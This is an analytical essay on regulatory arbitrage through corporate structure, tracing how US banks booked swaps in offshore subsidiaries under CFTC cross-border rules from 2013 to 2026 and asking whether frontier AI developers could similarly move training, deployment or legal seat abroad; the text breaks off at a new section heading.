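# Regulatory Arbitrage Through Corporate Structure: What Offshore Swaps Trading Suggests About Frontier AI

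## Legal entities, legal hooks and how frontier AI is produced

Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule, or none, applies to it while its economic substance stays much the same. Companies do it in tax, banking, privacy and employment law. One common method is to move the activity to a different company in the same corporate group, or to carry it out from another country. After 2010, large US banks did this with swaps, which are contracts to exchange future payments under an agreed formula, by booking trades in offshore subsidiaries. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, are also corporate groups with staff, machines and customers in several countries, and governments have begun to write rules for them.

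### Arbitrage, evasion and departure

Later writers often borrow the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's definition of regulatory arbitrage. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), arbitrage is possible when the rules treat a deal differently from what its economic substance would suggest. The parties then change the deal's form so that regulation costs them less, while the substance stays nearly the same. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, retells Fleischer's example of a company that incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, even though its shareholders could supervise it most easily if it incorporated in Delaware. The choice doesn't change the company's factories, staff or products.

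The Bermuda example is arbitrage between jurisdictions. Companies can also arbitrage between legal categories within one country, as when the internet radio company Pandora bought an ordinary radio station to qualify for lower music royalties. Facebook arbitraged between jurisdictions before the EU's data protection regulation took effect. It changed its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Privacy law was looser in the United States, and Facebook did not have to change its product.

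Scholars disagree about how broadly to define regulatory arbitrage. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) complains that some writers use the term for every kind of legal avoidance, and traces it to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation. The narrow sense, close to those origins, is the useful one for both swaps and AI.

Regulatory arbitrage differs from both evasion and real departure. Evasion means breaking a rule that applies. A trader who makes a deal in New York but falsifies the record to show that it was made in London has evaded the New York rule. Real departure means moving both the activity and its risks abroad, as when a bank sells its swaps business to an unrelated foreign buyer and keeps no exposure to it. Beylin (2020), in *Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets*, points out that when an activity and its consequences both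 leave a country, the country no longer has its reason for regulating the activity. Arbitrage worries regulators because the activity moves, on paper or in fact, while much of the risk stays at home or returns.

The line between arbitrage and evasion is less clear than the word "lawfully" suggests. Fleischer calls arbitrage a "perfectly legal" planning technique, but Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, objects to the phrase. Regulators miss a lot and have limited resources to sue over what they find, and only a small fraction of disputes reach a judge. A firm may therefore profit from a structure whose legality no court has tested, and some of what passes for arbitrage is probably evasion.

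### Parents, subsidiaries and branches

A subsidiary is a legally separate company that its parent company controls, usually by owning its shares. "Affiliate" is a broader term that covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies under the same parent. A subsidiary signs its own contracts, owns its own assets and owes its own debts. If it cannot pay, its creditors normally cannot collect from its shareholders, "absent some specific agreement to the contrary", in the words of a FindLaw commentary on US law. This rule also protects the parent, because it is a shareholder.

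A guarantee is one such agreement, in which the parent promises to pay the subsidiary's debts if the subsidiary does not. Suppose a subsidiary has $10 million in assets and owes $30 million. Its creditors lose $20 million unless the parent has guaranteed the debt, in which case the parent pays the shortfall. The people, work and office are the same either way, so who bears the loss depends only on the guarantee.

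Courts sometimes set the shield aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but only for abuses such as fraud or failing to keep the two companies' affairs separate. The leading US example is *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court case about the cost of cleaning up toxic sites. According to Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, the Court held that a parent is liable for its subsidiary's acts only if the veil can be pierced, and is directly liable only if it runs the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budgets and setting its general policies count as normal oversight, which does not make the parent liable.

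This has measurable effects on what companies do. Akey and Appel (2018), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used *Bestfoods* as a natural experiment. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or merely could have, while others already applied the narrow test. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the newly protected areas with plants elsewhere, both those with the same parent and those using the same chemicals. Over the next five years, the plants in the newly protected areas raised their toxic ground emissions by about 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, while output and employment barely changed. The increase in emissions was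 concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, where cleanup costs are most likely to exceed the subsidiary's assets and the parent benefits most from the protection.

That study shows that a legal separation between two companies under common control can change how carefully the group behaves, even when the business is otherwise unchanged. It is not evidence of arbitrage, because no plant moved and no group reorganised.

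A branch, by contrast, is an office abroad that is legally part of the same company. Beylin reports the view of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for most swaps, that a branch has no legal identity of its own, so its rights and obligations are the bank's. If a New York bank's London branch signs a ruinous contract, the bank owes the money, whereas a London subsidiary would owe it alone unless the parent had given a guarantee. This distinction holds for most purposes, although some private lawyers think the CFTC overstated it, because in an insolvency the law may ring-fence a branch's assets from the rest of the bank.

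Lawmakers and judges can also choose not to treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate. The U.S. Supreme Court held that coordination between a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary falls outside the antitrust provision against conspiracies between firms, because the two are one enterprise for this purpose. That treatment benefited the corporate group, but a statute could also treat a group as one enterprise in order to bind it.

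### What gives a law its hold

A country's law needs some fact that connects it to a firm. The word for that fact here is hook, and five kinds matter.

| Hook | Everyday example | What the firm must change to slip it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | A company registered in Delaware follows Delaware law on electing directors, wherever its offices are | Its legal seat |
| Place of conduct | A factory obeys the emission limits of the place where its chimney stands | The site of the work |
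| Customers | A foreign toymaker that sells in France must meet the safety rules for toys sold there | The market it serves |
| Effects | Producers who fix prices at a meeting abroad can face penalties in the country where buyers overpay | Where the consequences fall |
| Controlled input | A quarry cannot buy explosives without a permit | Its supplier or its technique |

Some hooks are much harder to avoid than others. Incorporation is the easiest, since changing it can be a matter of filing papers. *Regulating Offshore Finance* (Moon 2019) documents how offshore jurisdictions let commercial entities opt out of US federal regulatory statutes, even in disputes whose main connections are to the United States. Place of conduct is harder to avoid. In the pollution cases, the plant's location determined which liability standard applied, regardless of the parent's home or state of incorporation,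 so reincorporating in Bermuda would not have changed the standard. The customer hook is harder still because, as Beylin points out, the customer would have to move as well as the firm. Effects are the widest hook and also the vaguest, since somebody has to decide how large or direct an effect must be before it counts.

A statute can use several legal hooks. To escape it, a firm then has to avoid all of them, so escaping the statute is as hard as avoiding the most difficult hook.

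### When moving pays

Fleischer's test for whether a firm will bother is that the regulatory savings must outweigh the added transaction costs. Written out with time in it, restructuring pays when

C × T > M + V × T

C is the compliance cost the firm avoids each year, minus the cost of complying with the new location's rules. T is the number of years the arrangement lasts. M is the one-off cost of moving, including lawyers, new premises, new licences and disruption. V is the value the firm loses each year by working in the new structure instead of the one it would otherwise have chosen.

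Take an invented firm with invented numbers. It would save $50 million a year in compliance costs, pay $90 million once to move, and lose $20 million a year because the new location is less convenient. Over five years it avoids $250 million and gives up $190 million, so it moves. It breaks even after exactly three years. If it expects lawmakers to close the gap after two, it avoids $100 million at a cost of $130 million and stays put. And if the yearly loss is $45 million instead of $20 million, five years cost it $315 million, and it would need eighteen years to recover the cost of moving. (The sum ignores interest, and the chance that a court rejects the whole arrangement.)

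T deserves more attention than it usually gets. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy where a thing is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the two prices meet and the profit disappears. Partnoy argues that regulatory arbitrage does not correct itself this way. In one of his illustrations, the capital a bank must hold against a $100 share costs it $1, while the capital for a derivative with the same payoff costs only 50 cents. Trading does not narrow that gap. It lasts until the political process changes the rule, so estimating T means forecasting what legislators and regulators will do.

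C also varies from firm to firm. Partnoy cites a finding by Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz that banks constrained by capital requirements engaged in more arbitrage than unconstrained banks, as the inequality would predict.

Pollman's essay helps with V. She asks why there is not far more regulatory arbitrage, given that gaps between laws are abundant around the world. Part of her answer is that a firm can rarely choose one convenient rule from a country without taking on the rest of its laws. The firm also wants investors, skilled staff, a good brand and a place where its executives are happy to live, and public anger can be a further deterrent. V should include all of these factors, which do not appear in a comparison of statutes.

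### How frontier AI gets made

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for rules aimed at companies instead of models. It estimates that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten US firms are building them. Producing one takes five steps.

Producing frontier AI starts with chips. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, designs its AI chips in California and has relied mainly on TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, to make them. The chips go into a data centre, a building that supplies thousands of them with power and cooling. The AI developer may own the building, but often a cloud company owns it and rents out the compute (processing power).

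Training uses that compute to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. In the first phase, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across nearly the whole internet. Later phases refine its behaviour, partly by rewarding good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates from 2025 that these later phases took 10 to 20 percent of the training compute, a share many observers expected to grow. The phases can happen in different buildings, and the engineers who run them can work from another continent. The result is a very large file that can be copied without moving the original. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model.

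The next step is internal deployment, the developer's use of the model inside its own organisation. This can be valuable in its own right. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe developers trying hard to automate large parts of their own research. Internal deployment involves no outside customer, so a law that applies only to dealings with customers does not cover it. The last step is sale. The model usually stays in a data centre, and customers reach it over the internet under a contract that any company in the group can sign.

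A corporate group can spread the steps across several companies and countries. In an invented example, a US parent employs the researchers and owns the patents. Its Norwegian subsidiary rents a data centre from an unrelated landlord and fills it with chips made in Taiwan. A Singaporean subsidiary trains the model on those machines and owns the weights. The parent's staff in California use the model for research, and an Irish subsidiary sells access to European customers. Company law permits every part of this arrangement, which divides five steps among at least six companies, counting the landlord and the chipmaker, in five countries or territories.

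Whether moving would pay depends partly on M, which differs enormously from step to step. Changing which subsidiary signs the customer contracts may cost little more than legal fees. Moving a training run requires finding a data center elsewhere with enough scarce chips and the electricity to run them.

Such a move is not obviously harmful, either. Fleischer argues, and Beylin agrees in the case of swaps, that whether an arbitrage is good or bad depends on whether the rule it avoids makes society better off. Avoidance may have helped in Partnoy's example of exchange-traded funds, which developed partly as a way around costly rules on how mutual funds price their shares. Anyone who thinks those rules are inefficient should welcome that. Avoidance looks harmful in the pollution study, where the shielded plants spent less on keeping poisons out of the ground. Even when a rule is bad, the money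 firms spend avoiding it is wasted from society's point of view, and Fleischer thinks regulatory arbitrage makes law less transparent and accountable. Still, someone who believes an AI rule is useless or harmful has little reason to regret that firms avoid it.

In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala expects that developers who find safety audits too burdensome will consider moving to jurisdictions with lighter rules, and compares them to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to escape a king's tax. He offers no data, but there is data on the banks' swaps business, which is the closest thing to a test so far. Could frontier developers move training, deployment or their legal seat offshore as the banks moved their swaps, and which legal hooks, if any, would stop them?

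## How US swaps rules stopped at the offshore subsidiary

In the most common kind of swap, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. Both calculate what they owe on the same amount, called the notional, which neither party pays to the other. Suppose a US bank agrees to pay a French bank 4 percent a year on a notional of $100 million and to receive the market rate in return. If the market rate is 5 percent in the first year, the French bank owes $5 million and the US bank owes $4 million, so the French bank pays the $1 million difference. If the rate drops to 3 percent, the US bank pays $1 million.

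Businesses use swaps to transfer unwanted risks. Beylin gives the example of a natural gas producer that has borrowed at a floating rate and wants steady interest costs. The producer goes to a swap dealer, usually a large bank, which takes on the risk for a price. The dealer then tries to pass the risk along, most often through an opposite swap with another dealer. One customer's hedge can therefore start a chain of trades among banks, each relying on payments from the next.

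### Why the law looked abroad

In 2008 the US insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly failed because of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products had made the swaps, largely through an office in London, and AIG had guaranteed them. Losses on the swaps led to a downgrade of AIG's credit rating, trading partners demanded collateral, and both companies ran short of cash. According to the CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013), AIG escaped default only because the New York Fed put up more than $112.5 billion, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve supplied almost $70 billion more.

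AIG is an awkward example of foreign swaps endangering the United States, though it is the usual one, because AIG Financial Products was a Delaware corporation based in Connecticut and London was just one of its offices. Any law that covered US companies and their offices abroad would have covered the swaps traded there.

Other cases the CFTC cites involve companies that were actually foreign. Lehman Brothers' US parent had guaranteed swaps of its London subsidiary, nearly 130,000 of them by one estimate. A decade before the crisis, a Cayman Islands hedge fund that Long-Term Capital Management ran from Connecticut almost collapsed. It held swaps with a notional value of more than $1 trillion and had only $4 billion in capital. A parent may pay for a foreign affiliate's losses even when it has no legal obligation to do so. In 2007, for example, the investment bank Bear Stearns lent money to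 two failing Cayman funds it had sponsored.

### The duties and the statutory test

US law left swaps largely unregulated until Congress passed Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. Large dealers must now register, hold capital against losses, and tell customers about a swap's material risks. Many standard swaps must go through a clearinghouse, which replaces the contract between the two parties with a separate contract with each party. If the French bank in the example collapses, the clearinghouse still owes the US bank its $1 million. Many of these swaps must also trade on regulated platforms open to all qualified traders, rather than on the closed platforms where dealers used to trade with one another. For many swaps that do not go through a clearinghouse, the parties must post collateral, known as margin.

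Complying with these rules is expensive, and that expense is the C in the inequality for when moving pays. Beylin collects some estimates. By 2017 the top dealers had posted over $1.4 trillion in collateral. Holding a $1 trillion position in ten-year interest rate swaps for two years cost more than $400 million. The fifteen largest US dealers faced costs of about $5 billion just to build the compliance technology. Beylin acknowledges that these figures overstate the burden, because banks would spend something on managing risk under any law. The open platforms may also have threatened the profits dealers made from giving each other better prices than they gave customers.

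Congress also limited how far the duties reach abroad. Section 2(i) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which Dodd-Frank added, exempts activities outside the US from the swaps provisions unless they have a "direct and significant connection with activities in, or effect on," US commerce, or they break CFTC rules meant to prevent evasion.

This effects test does not mention where a company is incorporated or who owns it, and a regulator could plausibly have read it to cover any foreign subsidiary big enough to endanger its US parent.

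### Who counted as a US person

The CFTC had to turn that phrase into criteria a bank's lawyers could apply to thousands of trades. It published a draft for comment in July 2012 and issued the final version a year later as non-binding guidance. According to a later staff letter, CFTC (2025), the guidance was based largely on whether one or both parties to a swap were US persons or had a US person's guarantee.

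A company was a US person if it was organised under US law or had its principal place of business in the United States. A London branch of a New York bank therefore counted, because it was part of the same company. A London subsidiary did not count if it was organised and had its principal place of business abroad, even if the bank owned every share. The CFTC treated most investment funds as US persons if US persons held a majority, but it did not extend that ownership test to ordinary corporate subsidiaries.

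So the regulator applied an effects test largely by looking at legal identity, which a bank can choose for its trading arm. Using legal identity was practical because a bank can find out where its trading partner is incorporated much more easily than it can measure an effect on US commerce.

The CFTC knew about the weakness and built two safeguards into the guidance, one of which dealt with guarantees. Dan Berkovitz, a CFTC commissioner who opposed the agency's later retreat, explains in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule* (2020) that a swap a US company guarantees poses essentially the same risk to the US financial system as a swap the company makes itself. A guaranteed foreign affiliate therefore faced the dealer registration requirement, and many of the rules that come with registration, just as a US person did. The CFTC read "guarantee" broadly, to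 include other formal arrangements that support an affiliate's ability to pay.

The other safeguard covered what the CFTC called conduit affiliates. Suppose the London subsidiary makes the swap with the French bank and then makes a mirror-image swap with its parent in New York. If interest rates drop to 3 percent, the subsidiary owes the French bank $1 million and collects $1 million from its parent. The parent therefore bears the loss, even though the subsidiary's name is on the contract with the French bank. Under the guidance, the CFTC would treat an affiliate that regularly did this the same way as a guaranteed one.

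### The branch and the subsidiary

A US bank trading with a non-US party through a foreign branch owed seven duties that, on Beylin's reading, did not apply if a foreign subsidiary made the trade:

1. Clearing the swap through a clearinghouse.
2. Executing it on a regulated platform.
3. Posting and collecting margin if the swap is not cleared.
4. Keeping swap data records.
5. Reporting the swap, including real-time reports of transactions and reports of large positions.
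6. Reconciling and compressing portfolios, which means checking that both parties' records agree and cancelling swaps that offset each other.
7. Confirming the terms of the trade.

The difference between a branch and a subsidiary was slightly smaller if the subsidiary had itself registered as a dealer. The CFTC treated capital, risk management, and much of the recordkeeping and reporting as duties of the firm, so a registered foreign dealer had to meet them in some form whoever it traded with. The most expensive requirements, which were clearing, platform trading and margin, applied to individual trades, and the rules for these did differ between branches and subsidiaries.

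The branch got some relief through substituted compliance, which means meeting one country's rule by obeying a comparable rule of another. A London branch could satisfy several of the seven duties by following local law, provided the CFTC had found the local rules comparable to the US ones and as comprehensive. Beylin compares this to a tax credit for taxes already paid abroad, which prevents double taxation but does not exempt the income from tax. If the other country had no comparable rule, the branch still had to follow the American one.

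### One swap, four ways to book it

Take the swap with the French bank again, and assume that the French bank has no US guarantor and that the London subsidiary does not pass the risk back to New York. Under the 2013 guidance, the US bank could book it in four ways:

| Who signs | Status under the guidance | Rules on this swap | Who owes the French bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank in New York | US person | All seven duties, under US rules | The bank |
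| The same bank, through its London branch | US person | All seven duties, several of them through comparable foreign rules | The bank |
| London subsidiary with the parent's guarantee | Not a US person, but the swap counts towards dealer registration | Firm-level duties once registered; no trade-level duties, because the French bank has no US guarantor | The subsidiary, then the parent |
| London subsidiary without a guarantee | Not a US person, and the swap does not count towards registration | No trade-level duties; firm-level duties only if the subsidiary is registered for other reasons | The subsidiary alone |

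The interest rates, the notional and the French bank are the same in every row. Regulation drops most between the branch and the guaranteed subsidiary. With a French bank as the trading partner, dropping the guarantee affects only registration, which a dealer must seek once its relevant swaps exceed $8 billion notional.

The guarantee matters much more if the other party is the London subsidiary of a second US bank. If both subsidiaries have guarantees from their parents, the trade-level duties apply, although the subsidiaries may be able to meet them by following foreign rules. Those duties disappear if both parents withdraw their guarantees. Since dealers trade so much with each other, large US banks had a good reason to want their rivals to withdraw guarantees too.

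The London subsidiary still faced some regulation. In 2009 G20 leaders had agreed that dealers should report their swaps, clear the standard ones and, where appropriate, trade them on exchanges or platforms. But countries adopted these rules at different speeds, and Beylin notes that the United Kingdom did not impose the platform requirement. A bank that moved a trade to London therefore faced lighter rules than in the United States.

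### New York traders and vanishing guarantees

The guidance treated a swap as a foreign branch's own only if the employees who negotiated and agreed to it worked in a foreign branch, the swap appeared in the branch's local accounts, and it was the branch's swap for tax purposes.

The CFTC had said less about foreign companies with people in the United States. Footnote 513 of the guidance put swaps made through a foreign dealer's US branch under the trade-level rules. On 14 November 2013, CFTC staff added a place-of-conduct hook in an advisory. A foreign dealer that regularly used people in the United States to arrange, negotiate or execute swaps would generally have to follow the trade-level rules on those swaps, even if the other party was also foreign. The staff reasoned that these people were doing the core work of a dealing business, and that the CFTC had a strong interest in dealing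 that took place in the United States.

The advisory would have applied to a US bank's London subsidiary whose traders worked in New York. According to Berkovitz, foreign dealers, including wholly owned affiliates of US banks, protested. They argued that the risk was mainly in their home countries and warned that they might move their dealing business out of the United States. Twelve days after the advisory, the staff promised not to seek enforcement of it, and they kept extending that promise until 2020.

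A London branch had to keep its negotiators abroad to qualify for substituted compliance, which offered only modest relief. Oddly, a London subsidiary could have New York staff negotiate the same swap with the French bank and face none of the trade-level duties.

Scholars disagree about how this happened. The law professor Michael Greenberger blamed an "obscure footnote" for letting banks arrange and execute swaps in the United States while avoiding US rules. Beylin says this misstates how far the rules reached, and regrets that the press repeated it. But Berkovitz's chronology suggests that Greenberger was partly right about the outcome, if not the cause. The staff's promise let a foreign affiliate use US personnel in this way for almost seven years.

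Large US banks also stopped guaranteeing their foreign affiliates' swap debts. This de-guaranteeing required no new offices or traders, so M, the one-off cost of the move, was mostly for legal work. The lasting cost, V, depended on how much worse the subsidiary's terms would be once trading partners had a claim on it alone.

That cost may have been small. Berkovitz observes that trading partners probably expect a US parent to keep its subsidiary solvent anyway, because a default would badly damage the parent's reputation. Bear Stearns had done this in 2007. Because this expectation was not a formal arrangement, it fell outside even the broad 2013 meaning of "guarantee". The parent also remained exposed, because it still owned the subsidiary and any loss in London would reduce the value of its shares and appear in its consolidated accounts.

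Withdrawing the guarantees did not take the subsidiaries entirely out of US regulation. As of 2020, the banks that had done so had not tried to cancel the subsidiaries' dealer registrations. Berkovitz offers two possible reasons: the CFTC might still have decided that some other arrangement amounted to a guarantee, and it had proposed a much tougher rule in 2016.

### A lawsuit and a second regulator

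Financial industry trade groups thought the CFTC had overreached, and they sued. In *SIFMA v. CFTC* (2014), they called the way the agency had issued its guidance a "charade" meant to avoid judicial review. A federal district court in Washington rejected their challenge to the guidance that September. By Beylin's account, the court held that the guidance was a non-binding statement of policy but recognised that firms would "see the writing on the wall" and comply anyway.

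The ruling left the guidance in place, but its status was uncertain. Banks had spent heavily to follow a document that did not formally bind them, and the CFTC could revise it without the full process a binding rule requires.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the small share of swaps tied to a single security or a narrow group of them, treats US-based staff differently. When a foreign dealer works out whether it has to register under SEC rules, it must count swaps that US-based staff arrange, negotiate or execute, even if the other party is also foreign. ISDA and SIFMA's *CFTC-SEC Harmonization* (2026), a letter from two trade associations, complains that US rules can apply to an SEC-regulated swap solely because someone in New York worked on it, even though they do not apply to a similar ordinary swap with the same foreign client. The associations say this gives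 firms a reason to keep such work out of the United States.

They have an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is serious. A rule based on where the work is done still covers a bank that changes only the name on the contract, but it also rewards moving the work abroad, because a bank that does so avoids the rule.

### The proposal that would have closed the gap

According to Berkovitz, the CFTC proposed in October 2016 to treat foreign affiliates as US persons if they were consolidated subsidiaries of a US person, meaning that the parent included their results in its own accounts. Removing a guarantee would then not have freed an affiliate from US rules. To avoid the rules, a bank would have had to give up enough ownership or control that accounting standards no longer required consolidation, and it would have lost much of the affiliate's profit.

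A bank estimating T, the number of years its structure would last, must have seen the proposal as a possible end date. The CFTC never adopted the proposal, and in July 2020 it voted for a rule that took the opposite approach.

The 2020 rule covered dealer registration and several of the duties that come with it. It kept the basic definition of a US person, which excluded ordinary foreign subsidiaries. It narrowed "guarantee" to arrangements that give the other party a legal right to collect from the guarantor. It also dropped the conduit category, and US-based personnel no longer affected whether its requirements applied.

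The CFTC replaced the old safeguards with a new category, the "significant risk subsidiary", meaning a large foreign subsidiary of a US group that has more than $50 billion in assets. But it exempted subsidiaries supervised by the Federal Reserve, and those whose home regulators applied international capital standards and comparable margin rules. The agency expected "few, if any" of the 61 foreign dealers then registered to fall into the category.

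The majority reasoned that other countries have their own claim to regulate companies on their soil, which US law requires the CFTC to consider. It chose the narrower definition of a guarantee to match the CFTC's 2016 margin rule, so that firms would not have to make a separate assessment for each rule. It defended the exemptions by arguing that the Federal Reserve or a foreign bank regulator already supervised these subsidiaries closely.

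Berkovitz dissented on almost every point. He argued that the rule in effect encouraged US banks to book swaps in offshore affiliates while US staff did the work and the US parent kept the risk. If a subsidiary came near the size limits for a significant risk subsidiary, the group could set up another and split the business between them. He also thought the majority had ignored the lesson of the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, Congress had assumed that firms under bank-style supervision didn't need separate swaps regulation. That assumption proved wrong, and Congress required both kinds of oversight in Dodd-Frank.

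His best evidence is the CFTC majority's own acknowledgement that various kinds of support short of a guarantee "transfer risk directly back to the U.S. financial system". The CFTC adopted the narrower definition anyway, so the dispute was more about whether other regulators were already dealing with that risk than about whether it returned to the US.

Berkovitz's claim that the 2013 guidance had worked well is harder to accept, because he also reports that several US banks were already booking a material share of their trades with one another through foreign subsidiaries. The guidance had left that route open from the start, and the 2020 rule made it wider and more secure.

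The CFTC also loosened substituted compliance in 2020. It could now approve a foreign country's rules without finding them as comprehensive as its own, as long as some or all of them were comparable or would produce comparable outcomes. It could also weigh any factors it thought appropriate. Berkovitz objected that this was no standard at all and would make it very hard for the agency to refuse anyone.

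### Changes since 2020

The 2020 rule left the 2013 guidance in force for clearing, platform trading and reporting, and the 2016 rule in force for the CFTC's margin requirements, so a dealer might have to classify the same trading partner under three sets of definitions. On paper, the conduit category also survived in the areas the guidance still governed.

In December 2025 CFTC staff removed most of what was left. Their letter lets firms use the 2020 definitions for all of these requirements and disregard conduit affiliates when deciding whether the clearing, platform and reporting rules apply. Trade associations had requested the letter, arguing that the overlapping definitions created needless paperwork and discouraged foreign firms from trading with registered dealers, and the staff agreed that the burden was undue. In practice, the mirror-image swap between London and New York no longer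 triggers those rules, although the 2013 guidance treated it as a warning sign.

A staff letter is weak law because it binds only the divisions that issued it, they can withdraw it, and it lasts only until the commission writes new rules. In May 2026 ISDA and SIFMA were still asking the CFTC to write the US person definition into its regulations. Guarantees still mattered, because dealers had to count trades with foreign parties that had a US guarantor. ISDA and SIFMA wanted the CFTC to end that requirement too.

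US policy has kept moving toward lighter regulation. In *Keynote Remarks At ISDA Annual General Meeting* (2026), Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, called for the "minimum effective dose of regulation". He said that dealers from Japan, Mexico, the European Union and the United Kingdom could already meet the agency's capital and financial reporting requirements by following their home rules, and that the agency was working on further substitutions, including for margin. In July 2026, the CFTC ended routine position reports for large traders in physical commodity swaps, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 17, 2026)*. Those reports had been part of the fifth duty on the list, so ending them slightly narrowed the gap between branch and subsidiary by loosening the rule at home.

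## What swaps trading moved offshore and what stayed

Large US banks could avoid many swaps rules at little cost. Beylin used trading data to find out whether they did, in a 2020 study that he says was the first to test whether financial firms relocate in response to derivatives regulation. The study covers interest rate swaps, by far the largest part of the market, over about four years from late 2013, when figures on outstanding US swaps first became available.

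### Two ways of counting swaps

Beylin's method relies on a difference in how two US agencies count swaps. The CFTC publishes weekly figures for the US market, which on his reading leave out only swaps between two non-US parties. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, publishes quarterly figures covering US banks and all their subsidiaries, wherever they trade.

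If a New York bank makes a swap with a French bank, both the CFTC and the OCC include it in their figures. If the New York bank's London subsidiary makes the swap instead, the CFTC leaves it out because neither party is a US person. The OCC still includes it because the subsidiary belongs to the New York bank.

| Who makes the swap | In the CFTC figures? | In the OCC figures? |
|---|---|---|
| New York bank with a French bank | Yes | Yes |
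| Its London subsidiary with a US pension fund | Yes | Yes |
| Its London subsidiary with a French bank | No | Yes |
| A London sister company, owned by the bank's parent and not by the bank, with a French bank | No | No |

If US banks traded less, both the CFTC and OCC counts should fall. If they instead moved trades with foreign parties from New York to their London subsidiaries, the CFTC count should fall while the OCC count holds steady.

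Beylin found the pattern one would expect if trading had moved offshore. In the CFTC figures, dealers' outstanding notional fell from over $300 trillion to just over $150 trillion in about four years, while that of their customers, such as investment funds and companies hedging their interest costs, rose from about $64 trillion to $75 trillion. He reads the OCC figures as showing that US banks' worldwide activity stayed roughly level.

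Swaps between dealers fell by half while customers' swaps rose, which is puzzling because dealers had more customer risk to pass along. Beylin's explanation is that US banks were still trading with other dealers as much as before but had moved much of that trading into foreign subsidiaries, where the CFTC no longer counted it.

### How much of the fall US banks could explain

The fall might instead have come from other dealers. To judge how likely that is, Beylin estimated what share of US dealing belonged to US banks and their subsidiaries. He multiplied three proportions:

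0.96 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.46

Banks and their affiliates do about 96 percent of interest rate swap dealing worldwide. Foreign banks hold at most about a fifth of banking assets in the United States, so Beylin assigns the other 80 percent of bank dealing to US groups. Within those groups, the banks and their subsidiaries earn a little over 60 percent of the revenue from interest rate and currency trading, and sister companies earn the rest. Multiplying these shares, he estimates that US banks and their subsidiaries do approximately 45 percent of interest rate swap dealing.

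Other dealers handled the remaining 55 percent of US dealing. To cause a 50 percent fall on their own, they would have had to give up about nine-tenths of their US business. Beylin calls this arithmetically possible but highly improbable, which seems fair. But the estimate doesn't show how much of the fall came from US banks, and it doesn't strictly rule out that none of it did.

Its inputs are also rough. Beylin took the revenue share from the last quarter of 2017. OCC figures for all of 2013 give a share of about 80 percent, which would raise his estimate to 61 percent. In that case, the other dealers could not have caused a 50 percent fall even by leaving completely. But bank assets may be a poor guide to swaps dealing. Seven of the twelve groups that Beylin lists as controlling the major US dealers are foreign. If foreign banks did half the dealing, his estimate would drop to 29 percent.

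### Other reasons for falling notional

Notional can fall without anyone moving or reducing their risk. Suppose bank A pays a fixed rate to bank B on $100 million, B pays C, and C pays A, all on the same terms. Each bank's payments cancel out, so ending the swaps removes $300 million of notional and leaves every bank as exposed as before. This is called compression. Dealers do it on a large scale, and US rules have required it of them since 2013.

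Compression is a serious alternative to Beylin's explanation. It mainly affects dealers, who hold long chains of offsetting swaps, so it could cut their notional while customers' notional kept growing. Beylin argues that only an immense new efficiency in the wholesale market could have produced a real decline there, but he doesn't consider whether compression was one.

The timing of the decline also raises doubts. US banks' total derivatives notional peaked at $249 trillion in the third quarter of 2011, two years before the CFTC's cross-border guidance. The OCC attributed the general decline after that to compression and to calm markets, when firms had less need to hedge. Its news release about the last quarter of 2013 also cited weak client demand (OCC 2014).

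Beylin's comparison relies on US banks' worldwide activity having stayed level, but the OCC's headline totals fell. Compression and weak demand should reduce the worldwide count as well as the US one, so a level worldwide count would mostly rule them out as causes of the US decline. According to the OCC's *Quarterly Report on Bank Trading and Derivatives Activities* (2018), US banks and their subsidiaries held $194.6 trillion of interest rate derivatives at the end of 2013 and $130.4 trillion, a third less, at the end of 2017. Their swaps of all kinds, excluding credit derivatives, fell by 37 percent over the same four years.

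Beylin used a different OCC series, which sorts contracts by maturity, and reports only a minor decline in it. His article doesn't explain why the two series differ. The choice of series affects whether trading appears to have moved offshore. Beylin puts the fall in the whole US market, dealers and customers together, at over a third. US banks' worldwide business shrank by about as much on the headline totals, so those totals show little sign of migration.

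Much of the trading may still have migrated, because a bank that moved its swaps to a sister company in London would have removed them from both counts. The OCC also notes that former investment banks still do much of their trading outside the insured bank. The choice of end date matters too, because the interest rate total rose 19 percent in the first quarter of 2018, to $155.5 trillion.

The study has no control group, such as a similar market that the rules did not reach. It also has no real "before" period, because dealers had to register at the end of 2012 and start clearing many swaps in March 2013, months before the data begin. The CFTC figures can also fall without any US bank moving its trades, for example if a German bank starts trading with Paris instead of New York. Beylin accepts that foreign dealers probably contributed substantially to the fall, and that public data do not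 show by how much.

### What the banks did with their contracts

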